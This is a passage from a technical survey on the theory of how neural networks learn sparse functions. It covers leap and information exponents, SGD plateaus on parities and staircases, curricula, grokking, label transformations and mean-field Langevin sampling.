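For a function of one variable, the leap equals the information exponent, the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero Hermite coefficient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced this measure in 2021 for targets with one unknown direction. They showed that online SGD takes about d^max(k − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithms, when the information exponent is k. The proofs for larger leaps use the same strategy of comparing steady drift with accumulated noise. The information exponent describes only the start of training, but a network learning a function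 of several variables can go through several plateaus, and the leap counts the new variables at each one.

Abbe and colleagues showed this contrast with a single variable by training five-layer networks on Gaussian inputs with d = 500. The network trained on He3(z1) stayed on a plateau, while the one trained on He1(z1) + He3(z1) did not. Both targets have degree 3, but the second has leap 1 because the network can learn the relevant direction from the linear term at once.

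### What the proofs cover

The theorems use a modified form of SGD and a restricted set of targets:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and each relevant variable is one of the input coordinates.
- The network has two layers and a smooth activation, and each first-layer weight starts at ±1/√d.
- Training adjusts the first layer while the output weights stay fixed and tiny, and then trains only the output weights.
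- A projection after each first-layer step limits the size of the weights.

The projection corrects a problem caused by training the layers separately. While the first layer trains, the output weights are so small that the network fits almost nothing, so the error signal stays at full strength. Without the projection, the first-layer weights would keep growing after the layer has learned the relevant variables. In ordinary training, the output layer fits the new term, which stops the growth.

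For a single product of Hermite polynomials of total degree D ≥ 2, Abbe and colleagues prove that about d^(D−1) steps are enough to find all the relevant variables. Only neurons with a suitable combination of initial signs succeed, which is about half of all neurons when the target is a product of distinct variables. The paper also proves that the second stage then fits the target in two cases, z1…zD and HeD(z1).

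They also prove that this number of steps is necessary for their algorithm. If the first stage ends earlier by a large enough logarithmic factor, the hidden weights have barely moved. Then, for networks with up to order log d neurons, no choice of output weights brings the error below 1 − log(d)/d^D, close to the error of a network that outputs zero.

For sums of monomials, the main theorem requires each monomial to contain the one before and every leap to be at least 2. About d^(L−1) steps are then enough to find all the variables. The proof that the network goes on to fit the target applies only to products of distinct variables, with a suitable choice of activation.

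This theorem gives the right total but not the right length for each plateau. A constant step size has to be small enough for the largest leap L, so η is about d^(−L/2). A smaller leap k still needs a training time of d^((k−2)/2), which amounts to

d^((k + L)/2 − 1)

steps. For a leap of 4 in a function whose largest leap is 5, that is d^3.5 instead of d³. Abbe and colleagues recover d³ by starting with larger steps and reducing them at each stage, provided the leaps increase. In their simulations a constant step size already seems to give the shorter plateaus. They suspect that training both layers together limits the noise in some way, but they cannot yet analyse joint training.

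Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the network stays for a long time near one saddle of the loss after another. The pattern may look different when a large leap comes first, because different neurons then learn the later variables at different times. Abbe and colleagues expect a visible plateau only at the largest leap in that case.

The conjecture therefore remains unproved for b inputs that are bits instead of Gaussians, for general sums of monomials, and for ordinary SGD on all layers. The theorems also use random-sign initial weights, which do not have the rotation-invariant distribution that the conjecture assumes. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

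Experiments suggest that the pattern does not depend on the modifications. Abbe and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train five-layer networks on z1 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4z5z6, which has leap 3, with inputs of d = 50, 100, 200 and 400 bits. The plateaus became more distinct as d increased.

### How many queries a leap requires

Abbe and colleagues also prove lower bounds for correlational queries, and when the inputs are bits, the exponent in these bounds equals the leap. The proof extends the one for parity. They accept monomials one at a time, as long as each adds fewer than L new variables. Since the leap is L, this process must stop before accepting every monomial. Even if the learner is given the positions of all the variables found so far, which can only help, every remaining monomial contains at least L unknown variables.

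A query is a function with total squared weight at most 1, and the unknown variables of a monomial could occupy at least order d^L different sets of positions. The squared correlation between the query and the unknown part of the target, averaged over those sets, is therefore at most of order d^(−L). A learner with tolerance τ then needs at least about τ²·d^L queries. For fixed τ and a leap of at least 2, this lower bound grows with the same power of d as the conjectured total time of SGD.

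For Gaussian inputs the proved bound is only of order d^(L/2). The relevant variables may now lie along any direction, not just along the input coordinates, and one query can correlate with all the directions at once. Take the query

(x1² + … + xd² − d) / √(2d).

It has length 1. Its correlation with He2(u·x)/√2 is 1/√d for every unit vector u, so the squared correlation is 1/d. For products of two bits, the corresponding average is at most of order 1/d². (Strictly, CSQ queries are bounded, but the proof uses only their length.)

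This query gives the same answer for every direction, so it cannot locate u by itself. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the exponent for bits also holds for Gaussian inputs. But a query that averaged over only some directions might keep part of the stronger signal and still help locate u, so the smaller bound may not be just a weakness of the proof.

A large leap is an obstacle for learners that follow correlations with the label, but some other efficient algorithms can avoid it. Abbe and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka that goes beyond correlational queries. It learns Gaussian polynomials with few relevant directions from about d examples in about d³ operations, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the leap.

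### When a sum has a larger leap than its parts

Rotating a Gaussian input does not change its distribution, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, and a convenient choice can hide a leap. The function z1 + z2 + z1z2 appears to have leap 1. With the axes u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2 it becomes

√2·u1 + ½He2(u1) − ½He2(u2).

The variable u2 appears only with degree 2, so the leap is 2. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues therefore use the largest leap over all choices of axes.

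Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce this effect. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the target σ(v1·x) + σ(v2·x), where σ is the ReLU function and v1 and v2 are unit vectors at an angle of at most 90°. Each neuron alone has leap 1, but their sum has leap 2. To see why, let one axis bisect the angle between v1 and v2, and let the other run along v1 − v2. Reflecting the input across the bisector swaps the two neurons and leaves the target unchanged, so the target is an even function of the second coordinate and has no term of degree 1 in that coordinate.

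Li and colleagues train a network of the same form from very small weights, following the exact average gradient. Both neurons first turn towards the bisector of the target vectors v1 and v2, which is the direction of leap 1. They then separate and settle on v1 and v2. If the target vectors are perpendicular, the best pair of neurons on the bisector has a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 1.32 for a network that outputs zero. The first stage therefore removes 87% of the error before the neurons separate.

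The position on the bisector is a saddle. Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point with both weights nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle, and that every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves strictly downwards. This is a concrete case of Levine's objection that λ is defined for local minima, while a plateau may lie near a saddle, so the free-energy formula does not directly give a coefficient for this stage of training.

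The separation also depends on the overlap between the neurons' outputs, which is part of the squared error but is left out of the leap proofs. In those proofs the output weights are so small that each neuron responds only to its own correlation with the target. Li and colleagues prove that with this correlation alone, and weights of length one, the best position for every neuron is the bisector, so the neurons would not separate without the overlap. The leap still predicts which direction is learned first, but the simplified equations behind its exponent do not describe how the second stage occurs.

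Plateaus can also appear without a large leap. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) trained two-layer networks on z1, z1 + z1z2 and z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3, with Gaussian inputs whose variances fall steadily from one coordinate to the next. All three targets have leap 1 by the monomial count, yet the loss fell in one, two and three steps, respectively.

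Turnbull and colleagues predict these curves by replacing the network with a scale for each relevant variable and a coefficient for each monomial. In their equations, the rate for a monomial includes the standard deviation of each of its variables, so long products are learned more slowly when the variances are small. The predicted steps came at roughly the right times. Under the same equations, zizj takes √2 times as long to learn as He2(zi) when everything else is equal, even though both have leap 2.

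The agreement is empirical, since Turnbull and colleagues do not rigorously derive their equations from the network. The equations also treat all neurons alike, so they cannot describe neurons that specialise, as the two ReLU neurons do. Even so, the experiment shows that a plateau alone is not evidence of a leap greater than 1. When all the inputs have equal variance, the leap predicts how plateaus lengthen as d grows.

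### Finding variables and fitting the function

The leap measures how much training is needed to find the relevant variables. If the number of these variables is fixed, fitting the function afterwards does not change the power of d, but it can still add noticeably to the training time. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 with Gaussian inputs and d = 50. A two-layer network of 1,000 neurons quickly found the three variables but had trouble fitting the monomials. A five-layer network fitted them faster, although two layers are enough to represent the function.

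If the number of relevant variables P grows with d, fitting the function can become the main difficulty. The function z1 + z2 + … + zP + z1z2…zP has leap 1, because each variable appears in a linear term. Even after gradient descent has used these terms to find the variables, learning the parity of all P of them may be hard.

The hierarchical staircases that Ren and colleagues study avoid this problem because each new monomial is a product of at most D factors, each an earlier monomial or a single bit, and D stays fixed as d grows. New variables can enter only as single bits, so the leap is at most D. The function with a single long product is not one of these staircases when P is larger than D, because its last term needs P factors.

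In the functions that separate deep networks from shallow ones, only the first row, the pairs of bits, brings in new variables, so the leap is 2 for every d. The conjecture does not extend to this case, because P equals d. If it did, SGD would need about d steps.

Constant-depth networks fail here because much of the function lies in high-degree products. Ren and colleagues give each row of products the same total squared weight, which puts about half of the function's weight on products of at least √d bits. They prove that a constant-depth network with smooth activations and bounded parameters is close to a polynomial of degree much lower than √d. Such a polynomial has no correlation with the longer products, so the network must miss most of their weight.

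For these deep functions, a shallow network within the limits of the theorem has no accurate weights, so its posterior cannot concentrate on an accurate solution at any sample size. This differs from the long plateau on a parity, where accurate weights exist but SGD takes a long time to reach them, and the posterior may concentrate on them with far fewer examples.

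## Biased inputs, reused samples and other losses

In the slow cases so far, every input bit is a fair coin flip, SGD sees each example once, and the loss is the squared error. Changing any one of these can shorten training by a large power of d without changing the target function.

### Inputs that are not fair coin flips

Suppose each bit equals +1 with probability 3/4, so that its mean is 1/2, and the label is z1z2z3. Multiplying the label by z1 leaves z2z3, which has mean 1/4. The label itself has mean 1/8, so the product of the two means is 1/16. The covariance of the label with each relevant bit is therefore

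0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875,

while its covariance with every irrelevant bit is exactly zero. If the bits have mean μ and the parity has k bits, the covariance with a relevant bit is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). For uniform inputs μ is 0, and the signal vanishes for every k above 1.

A learner can now find the relevant bits one at a time. With d = 100, roughly 1,200 examples are enough for the three relevant bits to have the largest covariances with 99% confidence. With d = 1,000, roughly 1,500 are enough. A near miss also scores better than a random guess:

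| Bits a wrong guess shares with the target | Agreement, uniform inputs | Agreement, bits with mean 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.8% |

The reason is clearer after subtracting the mean from each bit. Write vi for zi − 1/2. Then

z1z2z3 = 1/8 + ¼(v1 + v2 + v3) + ½(v1v2 + v1v3 + v2v3) + v1v2v3.

In these centred variables the parity is a merged staircase. Its leap falls from 3 to 1, so the average gradient on the relevant weights is large from the start and the plateau disappears.

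The bias removes the difficulty of searching for the parity but hardly changes the amount of data needed to identify it. With d = 50 and k = 3, a learner with unlimited computation needs 23 examples with the bias and 21 without it to keep the chance of confusing the parity with another below 1%.

### Starting with biased inputs

A network that learns a parity from biased inputs may still fail on uniform ones. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) reports an experiment on parities of 20 bits out of 100, in which each input bit was +1 with probability 39/40. A typical input then has two or three bits equal to −1, whereas a uniform input has about 50. Inputs like the uniform ones do not appear in training, so fitting the biased data does not determine the network's output on them.

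Cornacchia and Mossel therefore used a curriculum, a deliberate ordering of the training examples. They trained on biased inputs until the network fit them, then switched to uniform inputs. A two-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons learned the parity in 16,000 epochs (rounds of training). Without the curriculum, the same network's output had no noticeable correlation with the parity after 25,000 epochs.

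The error on uniform inputs stayed at 1/2 during the biased phase and fell quickly to zero after the switch. This looks like the plateau in ordinary parity training, but here the experimenter sets its length by choosing when to switch. When Cornacchia and Mossel reduced the bias gradually instead, this error declined slowly, without a long plateau.

The best bias depends on k. If the mean is 1/2, the covariance for a 20-bit parity is only about 0.0000014, because μ^(k−1) is tiny. If the probability of +1 is 39/40, the mean is 0.95 and the covariance is 0.037, almost the maximum for k = 20. Too much bias also fails, because nearly every input is then all ones. In a sweep over starting biases for a ten-bit parity, training took more than 100,000 steps when the probability of +1 was near 1/2, and also when it was 0.001 or 0.999.

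Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a suitable two-stage curriculum learns any parity of k bits, for even k, in about d³k⁸ operations, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed error. The first stage finds the relevant bits from one large biased batch, and the second fits the output weights on uniform inputs. For a four-bit parity with d = 100, the bound is far larger than the number of possible four-bit sets. The bound is useful for long parities, because the exponent of d does not grow with k.

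The proof needs a loss based on covariance. With an ordinary correlation loss, the weights on irrelevant bits also receive a gradient, because both the label and those bits have nonzero means. Subtracting the means removes this gradient. A second theorem uses the more common hinge loss, but its bound is on the order of d^19 operations.

A biased start helps with parity because the same rule applies to every input. Cornacchia and Mossel also define functions that equal one parity when the number of +1 bits is below a threshold and a different parity when it is above. Biased examples can reveal the first parity and almost nothing about the second. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a function of this kind that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time, provided the second parity's length grows with d.

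### When the data already contain easy examples

A curriculum of this kind requires labelled examples from a distribution that the learner chooses. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed that advantage by comparing two learners that draw on the same mixture, in which a fraction ρ of the inputs are biased towards +1 and the rest are uniform. Only one of the learners trains on the biased inputs first.

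The learner can recognise the biased inputs by counting the bits equal to −1, without knowing the target. With d = 100, a biased input whose bits have mean 0.98 contains about one such bit, while a uniform input contains about 50. The experiments used a cut-off of 25.5, about five standard deviations below the uniform average.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi prove that, with the curriculum, a two-layer ReLU network learns any parity of fixed length in about d steps. If ρ is below about d^(−4) and the parity has at least six bits, noisy SGD on the unsorted mixture needs at least about d² steps. This lower bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth whose total size is of order d. It requires noisy gradients and very large batches, of order 1/ρ² examples, so it does not cover ordinary SGD.

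The theorem shows that the curriculum needs fewer steps, but not that it needs fewer examples. The learner must look through about 1/ρ examples to find one biased input, so the curriculum needs about d/ρ times the batch size in examples. At ρ = d^(−4) that is at least d^5, no fewer than online SGD is expected to need for a six-bit parity on uniform inputs.

Larger fractions of biased inputs also reduced the number of examples needed. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi trained a network with four hidden layers on a five-bit parity with d = 100, using ordinary SGD on all layers. When ρ, the fraction of biased inputs, was small, standard training needed about a million examples, the same as with uniform inputs. The curriculum reduced the number of examples most at ρ = 0.01. With the curriculum, 100,000 examples were enough for every parity length they tried. At ρ = 0.5 the curriculum increased the number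 of training steps, because standard training already included plenty of biased inputs.

The benefit was less consistent for sums of monomials. The curriculum helped the network learn z1z2z3z4z5 + ½z1z2z3z4z5z6. It made little difference for ½(z1z2 + z1z2z3z4z5z6), where z1z2 is easy to learn without it and the other four variables are the hard part. For a sum of two products with no shared variables, it helped only with the shorter one. The curriculum seems to shorten the first plateau more than later ones.

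Extra labels can have a similar effect when the inputs are uniform. Suppose each example of a four-bit parity comes with the running products z1, z1z2 and z1z2z3. A learner that fits these labels in order, using each result to find the next, searches for only one unknown bit at a time. With d = 100, it needs at most 394 correlational queries, the same as for the four-step staircase. With the parity label alone, it would need up to 3.9 million.

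### Training repeatedly on the same examples

If training reuses a fixed dataset instead of drawing fresh examples, a wide network can memorise the labels long before it finds the parity. Its training error reaches zero while its error on new inputs stays near 50% and may fall only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Edelman and colleagues credit Barak's group and Merrill and colleagues (2023) with observing grokking on sparse parity. Merrill's group investigated a competition between dense and sparse parts of the network. Both parts can fit the training labels, but only a part that computes the parity also fits new inputs.

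The dataset stays the same throughout a grokking run, and so does the posterior. The late improvement therefore cannot be the posterior transition that the free-energy formula predicts as n increases. If the posterior for that dataset already favours the parity, the delay is the time that training takes to reach the parity.

Edelman and colleagues carried out about 200,000 training runs on fixed datasets. They varied the width of a two-layer network from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the dataset from 100 to a million examples. Their main results were:

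- Wide networks learned the parity from far fewer than d^k examples.
- Extra width increased the success rate and reduced both the examples and the steps needed.
- Near the smallest dataset from which a network could learn, training took many more steps and often showed grokking.
- More data sometimes made training slower or less reliable, but this effect disappeared in wider networks.

The benefit of width is surprising because classical generalisation bounds predict that a network with more capacity will generalise worse. Edelman and colleagues explain it as a parallel search. Each neuron starts with different weights, and a few happen to have weights that make the relevant bits easy to detect. A wider network is more likely to contain such neurons.

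Edelman and colleagues make this precise with a sparse start, in which each neuron has weight 1 on s random inputs and weight 0 on the rest. All the weights can change during training. With d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 100, about one neuron in 10,600 starts with all four relevant bits among its inputs. These neurons have a much stronger signal, as in the pooled networks of Singh and colleagues. Edelman and colleagues prove that about (d/s)^k neurons and d²(s/k)^(k−1) log d examples are enough, and that the number of steps does not depend on d. They add that discarding small gradients removes the factor d².

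A neuron can also start with only some of the relevant bits. If each neuron starts with two of 1,000 inputs, about one in 83,000 starts with two of the four relevant bits. That neuron has two bits left to find instead of four, much as SGD does after learning the first part of a staircase. With s inputs per neuron, the theorem requires a width of about (d/k)^s and about (d/k)^(k−s−1) examples. For d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 2, that is 62,500 neurons and 250 examples, ignoring constants. The proof covers only the first gradient step, after which part of the network approximately computes the parity. In the experiments, starting with two inputs per neuron worked best.

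The query bound for gradient descent does not rule out these savings. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, a network with a million weights trained on 10,000 examples exceeds the bound's threshold after about one step, ignoring logarithms. The bound therefore does not explain why such a network might need many steps.

For networks that start with dense random weights, one conjecture is that repeated passes over the same examples reduce the number needed from about d^max(L − 1, 1) to about d^max(L/2, 1), where L is the leap. For a four-bit parity with d = 1,000, that would be a million examples instead of a billion. The conjecture cannot hold for every way of choosing the initial weights. Edelman and colleagues proved that, with a fixed number of inputs per neuron, order d² log d examples are enough to learn a k-bit parity for every even k. That is less than d^(k/2) once k is 6 or more, though the network's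 width grows like d^k.

Parity may also be a guide to some practical problems. Edelman and colleagues tested wide, sparsely initialized networks on 16 tabular classification tasks, where often only a few columns matter. Greater width improved results on almost all of the tasks, and on some the networks outperformed carefully tuned random forests, a standard method based on decision trees. The researchers call these comparisons preliminary.

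### Learning from functions of the label

With the squared error, all information about the target enters the average gradient through the label multiplied by a function of the input. Other losses can give access to correlations with the label's square, or with whether it exceeds some value. Take the target

y = z1z2z3z4 + z2z3z4 + z1z3z4 + z1z2z4.

Its shortest monomials have three variables, so its leap is 3 and online SGD should need about d² steps. Squaring y gives four squares, each equal to 1, and twice the product of every pair of monomials:

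y² = 4 + 2(z1 + z2 + z3 + z1z2 + z1z3 + z2z3).

In y², z1, z2 and z3 each appear alone, so a learner that can correlate y² with the input finds them one at a time. The variable z4 does not appear in y², but once the other three are known, it is the only unknown variable in the original monomials, so finding it is also a step of size one. The leap for a general statistical query learner is therefore 1 instead of 3.

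The absolute error, |f(x) − y|, provides this kind of access. Its derivative with respect to the network's output f is +1 if the output is above the label and −1 if it is below. Suppose the network outputs 1 on every input. The gradient then depends on whether y is greater than 1, which happens with probability 3/8 when z1 = +1 and 1/4 when z1 = −1. The average gradient can therefore distinguish z1 from an irrelevant bit.

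The network can use this signal only when its output is away from zero. At zero output, the gradient depends on the sign of y. Flipping z4 reverses that sign whatever the other three bits are, so the sign has no correlation with z1.

Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, turn this into a general definition of leap. They call a set of relevant variables detectable if there are

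- a function T of the label, and
- a function with mean zero for each variable in the set

such that the product of all of them has a nonzero average. The leap is then the largest number of new variables that some set must bring in, under the best sequence of detectable sets that covers all the relevant variables.

The loss determines the available functions T, which are its derivatives with respect to the prediction, one for each value of the prediction. For the squared error, each derivative is a constant plus a multiple of y, so the leap is the same as for correlational queries. For the absolute error, the derivatives are step functions of y at every possible threshold. Joshi and colleagues prove that these give the same leap as general statistical queries for every sparse function. The definition allows the variables to have any distribution as long as they are independent, so it also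 covers the parity with biased bits.

In their theorem, the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance must be of order d to the power of the leap, and some learner achieves this rate. The exponent is different if the learner must choose all its queries in advance. Each variable has a smallest detectable set that contains it, and the exponent is then the size of the largest of these sets. The four-step staircase on uniform bits has leap 1, but this exponent is 4 because z4 appears only in the product of all four variables. This matches the earlier result that methods with fixed features gain nothing from the staircase's shorter terms.

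For a function of P variables, the leap can be as large as P − 1 for one kind of query and only 1 for the other. The target above is an example with P = 4. Joshi and colleagues also show that, in the limit of wide two-layer networks, online SGD learns from order d examples when the leap for its loss is 1 and gets stuck within that time when the leap is larger. They do not prove the corresponding rates for larger leaps.

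The absolute error also fits the Bayesian description, because it is the negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant, when the label noise is Laplace instead of Gaussian. The true function has the lowest expected loss under both squared and absolute error. Switching from squared to absolute error changes the expected number of SGD steps for this target from d² to d, but the rough free-energy estimate for a network of fixed width stays at most of order d log d.

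### Why using an example twice can reveal y²

Reusing a batch can also provide functions of the label, even with the squared error. Consider one neuron with input u = w·x and suppose the network's output is close to zero. A gradient step on the example (x, y) adds a multiple of y·σ′(u)·x to the weights. On the same example, the neuron's input then changes by a multiple of

y·σ′(u)·(x·x).

For bits, x·x equals d, so a step size of order 1/d changes u by an amount of order one. Call the resulting multiple c. The next gradient on that example is proportional to

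y·σ′(u + c·y·σ′(u))·x ≈ [y·σ′(u) + c·y²·σ′(u)·σ″(u)]·x.

The second term contains y², and its average over many examples gives the correlations that the squared error otherwise hides. A fresh example x′ does not have the same effect, because x·x′ typically has a magnitude of only about √d. With d = 100, the change in the neuron's input is about ten times smaller than when x is reused, and its sign varies from pair to pair.

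None of this helps with an exact parity. Its label is always ±1, so y² is always 1 and the new term depends only on the inputs. More generally, SQ and CSQ are equivalent for ±1 labels, and Joshi and colleagues find that the two leaps are therefore equal for all such problems. On uniform inputs, a k-bit parity has leap k for both the absolute error and the squared error. Repeated passes can still reduce the number of examples needed to learn a parity, but not by revealing y².

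### One unknown direction

The effect of label functions is easiest to calculate for Gaussian inputs when the label depends on a single unknown direction. This is called a single-index model. Take y = He3(u) = u³ − 3u, where u is the component of the input along that direction. Its information exponent is 3, because the average of y·u is zero. The average of y³·u, however, is

945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

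Cubing the label therefore reveals the direction through a term of degree 1. Damian and colleagues introduced the generative exponent in 2024 to describe this. It is the lowest degree above zero at which some function of the label correlates with a Hermite polynomial of u. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, summarise its values for several functions:

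| Label | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
| He3(u) | 3 | 1 |
| He4(u) | 4 | 2 |
| u² exp(−u²) | 4 | 4 |

The generative exponent never exceeds the information exponent, and the two are equal for u² exp(−u²). This function has no term of degree 2, because the average of u² exp(−u²)·(u² − 1) is zero, even though the function looks quadratic near zero.

For polynomials, the generative exponent is at most 2, and it equals 2 only when the polynomial is even. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues, Dandi and colleagues (2024) and Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that SGD can exploit this by reusing batches. SGD can then learn any polynomial of one direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, which essentially closes the statistical–computational gap.

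When the generative exponent s is 3 or more, about d examples determine the direction, but efficient statistical query algorithms still need at least order d^(s/2), and ordinary online SGD needs at least about d^(s−1). With d = 1,000 and s = 4, these figures are a thousand, a million and a billion. Strictly, the statistical query bound applies to detecting that a direction exists, which is generally assumed to be no harder than finding it.

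Chen, Wu and colleagues give a polynomial-time, gradient-based method for two-layer networks that needs only about d^max(s/2, 1) examples. It perturbs the weights to strengthen the signal and uses a general form of gradient that allows for changed losses and reused batches. In simulations on u² exp(−u²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as the theory predicts. The method removes the part of the delay caused by plain SGD, but not the part between d and d^(s/2), which applies to all efficient statistical query algorithms.

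Functions of several directions behave similarly if the number of directions is fixed. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) explains that the method of Sitan Chen and Meka works by transforming the label to reduce the leap to at most 2. This gives a first estimate of a relevant direction, from which gradient descent can learn the rest. But the advantage can disappear if the number of directions grows as a power of d. The same paper proves that suitable polynomials can then make the exponent of d for statistical query learners arbitrarily large, even when the learner may use any function of the label.

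## Sampling from the posterior on sparse parity

The free-energy formula only estimates what the posterior contains. A direct check would draw networks from the posterior, and a small change to gradient descent does this in principle. Langevin training adds weight decay and Gaussian noise to every step:

w ← w − η[∇L(w) + γw] + √(2ηT)·ξ

Here L is the average loss on a fixed dataset, η is the step size, γ is the strength of the weight decay, and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The temperature T sets the size of the noise.

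### Why noisy descent samples a posterior

Take a single weight and write U(w) = L(w) + γw²/2. Imagine many copies of the run, spread out with density p(w). The downhill drift carries copies along at a rate of −U′(w)·p(w), and the kicks carry them from crowded places to empty ones at a rate of −T·p′(w). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel. Then p′/p = −U′/T, and so

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T − γw²/(2T)).

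The first term is the usual factor exp(−nL(w)) if T = 1/n, and the second is a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ. With 1,000 examples and a prior variance of 1, T and γ are both 0.001. The same argument works for any number of weights, provided the steps are small.

The calculation gives the final distribution but not the time needed to reach it. If a run has to climb by h in U/T, the waiting time grows roughly like e^h, so a climb of 10 multiplies it by about 22,000.

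### Order d examples, exponential time

Mean-field Langevin dynamics applies this rule to a very wide two-layer network whose output is the average of its neurons. The distribution of the neurons then describes the network, and the loss is a convex function of that distribution. The training objective is the loss plus T times the relative entropy between the neurons' distribution and a Gaussian, and it has a single minimum.

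In *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, Suzuki, Wu and colleagues prove two guarantees for k-bit parities with tanh neurons and clean labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the classification error is at most of order d/n, so a constant multiple of d examples is enough for any fixed accuracy. With at least order d² examples, the error falls exponentially in √n/d. The number of relevant bits k doesn't affect the power of d in either guarantee. Both require the e^(O(d)) width and number of steps mentioned earlier.

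The exponential comes from the low temperature needed to fit the parity. A distribution of neurons that computes the parity can have a relative entropy of order k(log k)²·d. Fitting the parity reduces the loss by only a constant, so it lowers the objective only if T is below order 1/d. The speed of convergence depends on the log-Sobolev constant, and the general bound on this constant is proportional to exp(−4B/T), where B limits how strongly the loss can act on one neuron. With T near 1/d, the exponent is of order d.

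Suzuki and colleagues reduce the computation by annealing, halving the temperature in each round. As the logistic loss falls, its effect on each neuron falls too, so B/T stops growing from round to round. The exponent then no longer depends on the final accuracy, but it still depends on d.

Singh and colleagues point out that on the order of k tanh neurons are enough to represent the parity. The guarantee requires the extra width to keep a finite network close to the mean-field limit, and the required width depends on the same log-Sobolev constant.

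The computation actually needed may be far below this bound, since the proof uses little about the loss except that it is bounded. With d = 100, e^100 is about 10^43, while exhaustive search for a four-bit parity checks only 3.9 million sets.

The guarantee also concerns a sharper distribution than an ordinary posterior. For a network of N neurons, the process weights the average loss by N/T, whereas an ordinary posterior weights it by n. If T is near 1/d and n is near d, each example counts roughly N times. The result therefore confirms that order d examples contain enough information for a network to learn the parity, but it doesn't establish the sample size at which the ordinary posterior changes.

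### Structured inputs and other targets

Mean-field Langevin dynamics can learn a parity from fewer examples and with a narrower network when the structure of the inputs helps identify the relevant bits. In *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, Nitanda, Oko and colleagues studied parities whose input coordinates have different magnitudes, and found this reduction when the large coordinates were also the relevant ones.

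*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) extended the approach to any function of a fixed number of unknown directions. The number of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which is at most about d and can be much smaller when the inputs have low-dimensional structure. This number doesn't depend on the leap or the generative exponent. For u² exp(−u²), whose generative exponent is 4, the method therefore needs about d examples, while efficient statistical query algorithms need at least order d².

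Learning from fewer examples again takes more computation, which can be exponential in the effective dimension. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues obtain polynomial time in some cases by confining the weights to a compact curved space such as a sphere. This requires further assumptions, and under similar assumptions the time is still exponential when the weights are unconstrained.

Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, studied the stationary distribution of such a process on a sphere. For Gaussian inputs and a suitable activation, the neurons concentrate around the hidden directions at low temperature, even though the entropy term penalises concentration. The transition is sharp and occurs at a temperature of order one. With one hidden direction, the prediction error is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.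 These results don't imply that training reaches the stationary distribution quickly.

### A phase diagram for parity

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) used the Langevin rule to train ordinary-sized networks of 512 ReLU neurons on a parity of 4 bits out of 35. They tried ten dataset sizes from 10 to 10,000 examples and seven noise levels κ from 0.0005 to 0.1, where T = 2κ², with three runs per setting. They added no noise to the labels.

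The test error is high when the dataset is small or the noise is strong, and low elsewhere in the diagram, with a sharp boundary between the two regions. At κ = 0.005, the networks did not learn the parity from 100 examples but did learn it from 1,000. For comparison, d³ is about 43,000. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 neurons were strongly correlated with the parity, and in those neurons the weights on the four relevant bits were much larger than those on the other bits.

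The loss is an average and the noise level κ stays fixed as the dataset grows, so extra examples don't give the data more total weight against the prior. In an ordinary posterior for label noise with standard deviation s, κ would fall as s/√n. With s = 0.5, κ would be 0.05 at 100 examples and 0.005 at 10,000. Increasing n in the free-energy formula therefore corresponds to moving diagonally across the diagram, towards more data and less noise.

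Memorisation is a likely reason that the number of examples matters even when their total weight is fixed. With 100 examples, a network of 512 neurons can usually fit every label by adjusting its output weights alone. Memorising more labels requires larger changes to the weights, which the prior penalises, while the penalty for computing the parity stays the same.

Göring and colleagues compared the networks with two approximate theories of the posterior. The simpler one treats each neuron as an independent draw from a single distribution that depends on the average output of all the others. It predicts a transition, but its predicted error falls much too slowly afterwards. In the trained networks, neurons that happen to align with the parity receive larger gradients and align further. They also reduce the error that the remaining neurons could learn from, so weight decay outweighs the gradient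 in those neurons. The simpler theory averages over neurons, which removes most of this specialisation.

The second theory restores it by giving each input coordinate its own adjustable prior variance. When the weights on a relevant bit grow, the variance for that bit increases, which lowers the penalty on those weights and lets them grow further. This theory closely matches the position and sharpness of the boundary.

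Göring and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the critical noise κ² scales as 1/√(dk) in the simpler theory and as 1/√k in the second. However, the second result assumes that the weights on the relevant bits already vary slightly more than the others, which is the difference a learner has to find.

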